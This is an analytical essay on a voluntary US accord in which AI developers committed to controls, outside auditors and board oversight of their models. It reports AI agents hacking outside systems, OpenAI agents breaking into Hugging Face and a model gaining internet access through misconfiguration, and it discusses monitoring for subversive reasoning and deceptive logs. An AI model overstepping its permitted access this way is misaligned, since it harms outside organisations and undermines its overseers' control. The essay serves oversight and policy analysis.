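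The companies are firmer in the closing lines, where they write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not anyone requires it. An outsider can therefore fairly hold every signatory to all four layers, although it would be hard to say exactly what each layer requires them to do.

The biggest problem is the phrase "as intended". Suppose a company designs its monitoring to catch half of all attempts by its models to reach forbidden systems. The models make 1,000 attempts, the monitoring catches 500, and the auditor truthfully reports that it works as intended. The auditor has done what Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review, but nobody has done an adequacy review, which would assess whether missing 500 attempts is acceptable.

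### What the companies left out

The signatories chose neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. In Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, AI governance expert Luiza Jarovsky complains that the companies did not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls", or propose a way to measure them. Until the companies agree on audit standards, clean reports on Google and Meta could mean quite different things.

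They also have no duty to publish the results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out. This weakens even a good audit. Let *b* be the share of breaches that the auditor misses, as before, and let *q* be the chance that a breach it finds becomes known outside the company. If the audit is the only way to catch a breach, the chance of public discovery is

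*p* = (1 − *b*) × *q*

If an auditor catches 80% of breaches and publishes every finding, *p* is 80%. If outsiders learn of only a quarter of its findings, *p* falls to 20%. The developer in the earlier example kept its promise only when *p* exceeded 25%, so this audit would no longer deter it. A private finding could still change the company's conduct if the board acted on it, which makes the fourth layer more important.

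The Accord carries no penalty for violations, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored it would risk its reputation and perhaps the goodwill of an administration that had forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June. The threat of government retaliation is real, but it depends more on the president's mood than on anything the companies signed.

The Accord gives neither the auditor nor the board committee explicit power to stop a release. The committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes problems, but the Accord sets no deadline for fixing them. A developer could release a model with a fault that its auditor had already reported, fix it days later, and say that it had kept its commitment. A board can normally overrule its managers without the Accord's permission, but this is a weaker check where the chief executive controls the board. Mark Zuckerberg,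 for example, holds most of the voting power at Meta.

### The dates agreed in December

On 3 December, officials met the signatories to discuss how to carry out the Accord. CNA (2026) quotes parts of the White House statement that followed, and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from a Russian state news agency, quotes a longer passage about the technical controls. The White House used different verbs for different items:

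| Item | Date | White House wording | The least that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | 31 December 2026 | Agreed to "form" | Staff with that assignment |
| External auditor | 31 December 2026 | Agreed to "hire" | A signed contract |
| Technical controls | 31 December 2026 | Agreed to "announce" a "roadmap and timeline" | A published plan |
| Minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | "Committed to having in place" | A written document |
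| Board committee's review of compliance | 31 January 2027 | "Will aim to" have it meet | A serious attempt to arrange a meeting |

By the end of December, the companies only have to produce a plan for technical controls, and the plan can set any date for finishing them. The commitment on board committees has the weakest wording, because companies only have to aim for January. A company whose committee first meets in March could still say it had kept the commitment.

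The auditor's job also changed between September and December. The Accord describes an auditor or evaluator that assesses whether a company's controls work. In December the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An outside laboratory that tested a finished model for dangerous abilities could claim to meet the December wording without looking at the controls.

The companies have to hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards, so an auditor may start without a finished standard to audit against. The auditor is also unlikely to finish in time for the board committee's first meeting. METR took about ten weeks to review one Anthropic report in 2025. An auditor that started on 31 December and worked at that speed would finish around 11 March.

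Reports differ on who made these promises. CNA lists SpaceX among the companies at the meeting, while Sputnik lists xAI. Musk runs both, but outsiders need to know which company's board should set up the committee. The dates also come from a government statement. A signatory that published the same list under its own name would find it harder to claim later that it had agreed to less.

### The Super Intelligence Force

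The officials who met the companies belong to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the Department of War; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the force answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

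Trump gave the Force the job of keeping America in the lead in AI, so it may be reluctant to criticise the companies it expects to maintain that lead. It also has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can't fine a company or demand its records. However, Ferguson's own agency has legal powers over deceptive business practices and was already investigating AI developers. If a company falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor, he would be well placed to notice.

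Clayton has sounded tougher than the Accord. In a television interview on 17 October, according to MeriTalk, he said that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat". His priority is a process for companies to report incidents quickly and for government and industry to respond together. He gave a reason to consider making reports mandatory: the incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted to the State Department. Officials had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems and to prevent a repeat.

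In a television interview, he also rejected the excuse that an autonomous agent had acted on its own. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of products that hack websites. The principle is useful, but his statement doesn't change liability law.

A reporting rule only helps if someone notices the incident. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity six days after its agents had finished breaking into Hugging Face, and PYMNTS reports that some organisations never noticed that AI models had broken into their systems. The Accord's first layer could help if the companies build monitoring good enough to detect what their agents are doing.

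The Force has 120 days from its creation to send Trump its recommendations, so its report is due around 1 February 2027, one day after the last of the December deadlines. The Force will be able to count the companies that hired an auditor, but it will probably have few audit findings to learn from.

### An industry body with government permission

The plan for the Force also includes a possible self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes rules for its own industry and enforces them on members. Clayton may let industry leaders set one up to write safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations includes self-regulation among the Force's priorities, along with talks with China and the security of models whose weights anyone can download.

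American stockbrokers already have such a body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). It writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or expel them. It can do this because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and reviews its rules, and because federal law requires most brokers to join. A broker that dislikes an inspection can't leave FINRA and keep trading with the public.

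An AI body created with only the Force's permission would have neither advantage. It would resemble Responsible Care in the 1990s, when the chemical association never expelled a member, more than the nuclear industry's institute, which could report a bad result to a regulator that could shut down a plant. Congress could supply what is missing by requiring frontier developers to join.

Antitrust law is another reason to involve Congress. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the signatories' regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Agreeing to delay a rival's launch over a failed safety audit would be much riskier for competitors than discussing good practice. A law could allow such agreements under government supervision.

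Smaller companies might worry that the six signatories would write rules that suit themselves. AFP reports that Nadella welcomed embedded evaluators but similarly cautioned that a handful of organisations should not control oversight. A majority of independent directors on the new body's board would reduce this risk. Foreign developers are harder to deal with, because an American industry body has no power over a Chinese company that publishes its model weights for anyone to use.

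### How much an audit can prove

Eight months before the Accord, Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors judge developers against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The Accord provides for an outside auditor but does not require a standard or guarantee access.

Their scope is also wider, covering deliberate misuse of models, harm that models cause unintentionally, theft of model weights or user data, and social effects such as people depending on chatbots. The areas named in the Accord fall mainly under the first two. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine both the company and its models.

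With each step up their four AI Assurance Levels, the auditor gets more evidence and takes less on trust.

Suppose a developer claims that its models can't reach the internet during training. The following examples are hypothetical, but they illustrate the differences:

- **Level 1.** Over a few weeks to a few months, the auditor reads the design of one training system, asks engineers about it and looks at a sample of test results that the company has chosen.
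- **Level 2.** The auditor takes longer and looks beyond that system. It selects its own sample of network logs, interviews staff from several teams and checks whether other training systems have the same protection.
- **Level 3.** The auditor keeps coming back, runs its own attempts to reach the internet from inside and compares the company's logs with records from other sources, so that a false log would stand out.
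- **Level 4.** The auditor monitors network traffic continuously with equipment that the company can't alter. It could rule out any significant deception about internet access.

In OpenAI's September incident, a configuration error gave a model limited internet access. A level 1 auditor who read only the design might have approved the system despite its wrong settings, whereas a level 2 auditor would have had a better chance of finding the error.

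Brundage and colleagues recommended that frontier developers start at level 1 and that the most advanced aim for level 2 in the near term. The Accord's wording would allow an audit at level 1 or below, because a company could hire an evaluator, give it no internal records and let it test a public model for a week. Signatories can go further, and METR's access at Anthropic already exceeds what a level 1 auditor would need.

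### Testing the promise to hire an auditor

Wang and colleagues turned the 2023 commitments into yes-or-no indicators only after companies had published their evidence. Outsiders can write the criteria for the Accord's auditor promise before the deadline. These six would cover most of what matters:

1. **Has the company engaged a named outside auditor or evaluator by 31 December 2026?** Evidence: an announcement that the auditor confirms, with the date of the contract.
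2. **Is the auditor independent?** It should have no significant other business with the company, and its pay should not depend on its findings. Evidence: both sides' disclosures of ownership, contracts and fees.
3. **Does the assignment cover the company's controls, monitoring and detection?** Evidence: the published scope of work.
4. **Can the auditor examine internal records and question staff?** Evidence: the access terms, confirmed by the auditor.
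5. **Does the auditor report to an independent board committee?** Evidence: the committee's charter and the dates on which it received reports.
6. **Can the auditor publish an unfavourable conclusion if the company objects?** Evidence: the publication clause in the contract.

The first, third and fifth criteria come from what the companies agreed. The second defines "independent" as the researchers' September open letter does. The fourth and sixth go further than the Accord, so a company could fail either and still keep its literal promise.

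A single organisation should have to meet all six. Otherwise a company could hire an independent evaluator that sees very little and a business partner that sees everything, then claim credit for both independence and access.

The table applies the criteria to arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI had announced by early December. "Unknown" counts neither for nor against a company.

| Criterion | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI |
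|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Named and engaged | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| 2. Independent | Yes | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| 3. Covers controls, monitoring and detection | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| 4. Internal records and staff | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| 5. Reports to a board committee | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 6. Can publish bad news | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |

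METR does best because it can set its own questions at Anthropic and so could examine all the controls, although being able to do so is not the same as being assigned to. It would be perverse to mark Anthropic down for choosing an auditor that takes no payment, even if a strict reader might object that Anthropic therefore hasn't "hired" METR.

Accenture fails on independence because it has other business with Anthropic. Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* adds that Accenture, like Anthropic, would invest at least $1 billion in the evaluation effort. An auditor with that much money in a joint project has a reason to keep the project going. Most of the other questions about Accenture can't be answered yet because Anthropic had not settled the details in September. Accenture also plans to evaluate other AI companies, so the same questions could apply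 to those evaluations.

Apollo fails on scope because none of its four questions covers whether the controls keep models out of other people's systems, though one concerns OpenAI's ability to detect subversive reasoning. METR has provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again, which would fill part of the gap.

Google and Meta gave METR access to internal models for a study early in 2026, but that study ended before the Accord existed. xAI has agreed to let the American government test its models, which is not an audit of its controls. None of the four companies in the last column had missed the 31 December deadline for naming an auditor, which was still ahead.

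It is unknown whether any company meets the fifth criterion, although it would be the easiest to check. A company could publish the names of the committee's members and say whether the auditor can speak to them without managers present.

### Whether the companies can police themselves

Supporters of the Accord think it gets results faster than passing a law would. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes David Sacks as saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The companies agreed on dates 65 days after signing, while the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits, had still not become law. The companies also know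 their own systems best and can change a standard in a week when a new danger appears.

The speed is an advantage, but the companies agreed quickly partly because they agreed to so little. Tom Wheeler makes this criticism in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), arguing that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called the Accord "deeply unimpressive" for much the same reason.

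Huang argues that the companies have a commercial reason to behave well. "Safety is how trust is earned," he said at the signing. This incentive works when customers can tell a safe company from a careless one. If two developers have both hired auditors but no findings have been published, a hospital choosing between them has to treat them as equally safe, and the developer that spent more on safety gets nothing for it. Huang's argument is therefore a good reason to publish audit results, which the signatories have not promised to do.

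By contrast, the former CFIUS official argues that nothing in the Accord changes the commercial incentives to keep testing ever more capable models. Supporters can answer that companies also face legal pressure. California and the EU already enforce some safety duties, and a company that lied to customers about an audit could face a deception case. That is a fair reply for the largest developers, but supporters who make it concede that much of the deterrence comes from laws rather than self-policing.

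According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, an internal team like the one in the second layer would not have been enough, because executives did not act on what staff told them. The Accord's fourth layer addresses this sensibly by giving safety staff and auditors a route to the board. Outsiders won't know whether the route works until a committee overrules an executive who wants to launch.

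A voluntary agreement also leaves out companies that don't want to join. Just Security, a law and policy journal, made this objection to the June order on government testing, arguing that a safety regime exists to "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". The Accord has the same weakness, since a developer that refuses to sign won't even face questions on 1 January. The six signatories are probably among the companies that need the least persuasion to hire an auditor.

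Critics and supporters also disagree about whether the Accord will lead to laws or delay them. The companies wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, read the document as an agreement not to be regulated. That reading is unfair to at least one signatory, Amodei, who had argued two weeks earlier for a law requiring transparency and outside audits at every American frontier developer. He told reporters at the signing that the Accord was only "a start".

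The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks, PYMNTS reports. These banks, which might be victims of a rogue model, had to present their plans two months before the Accord's signatories had to announce a timetable for controlling such models.
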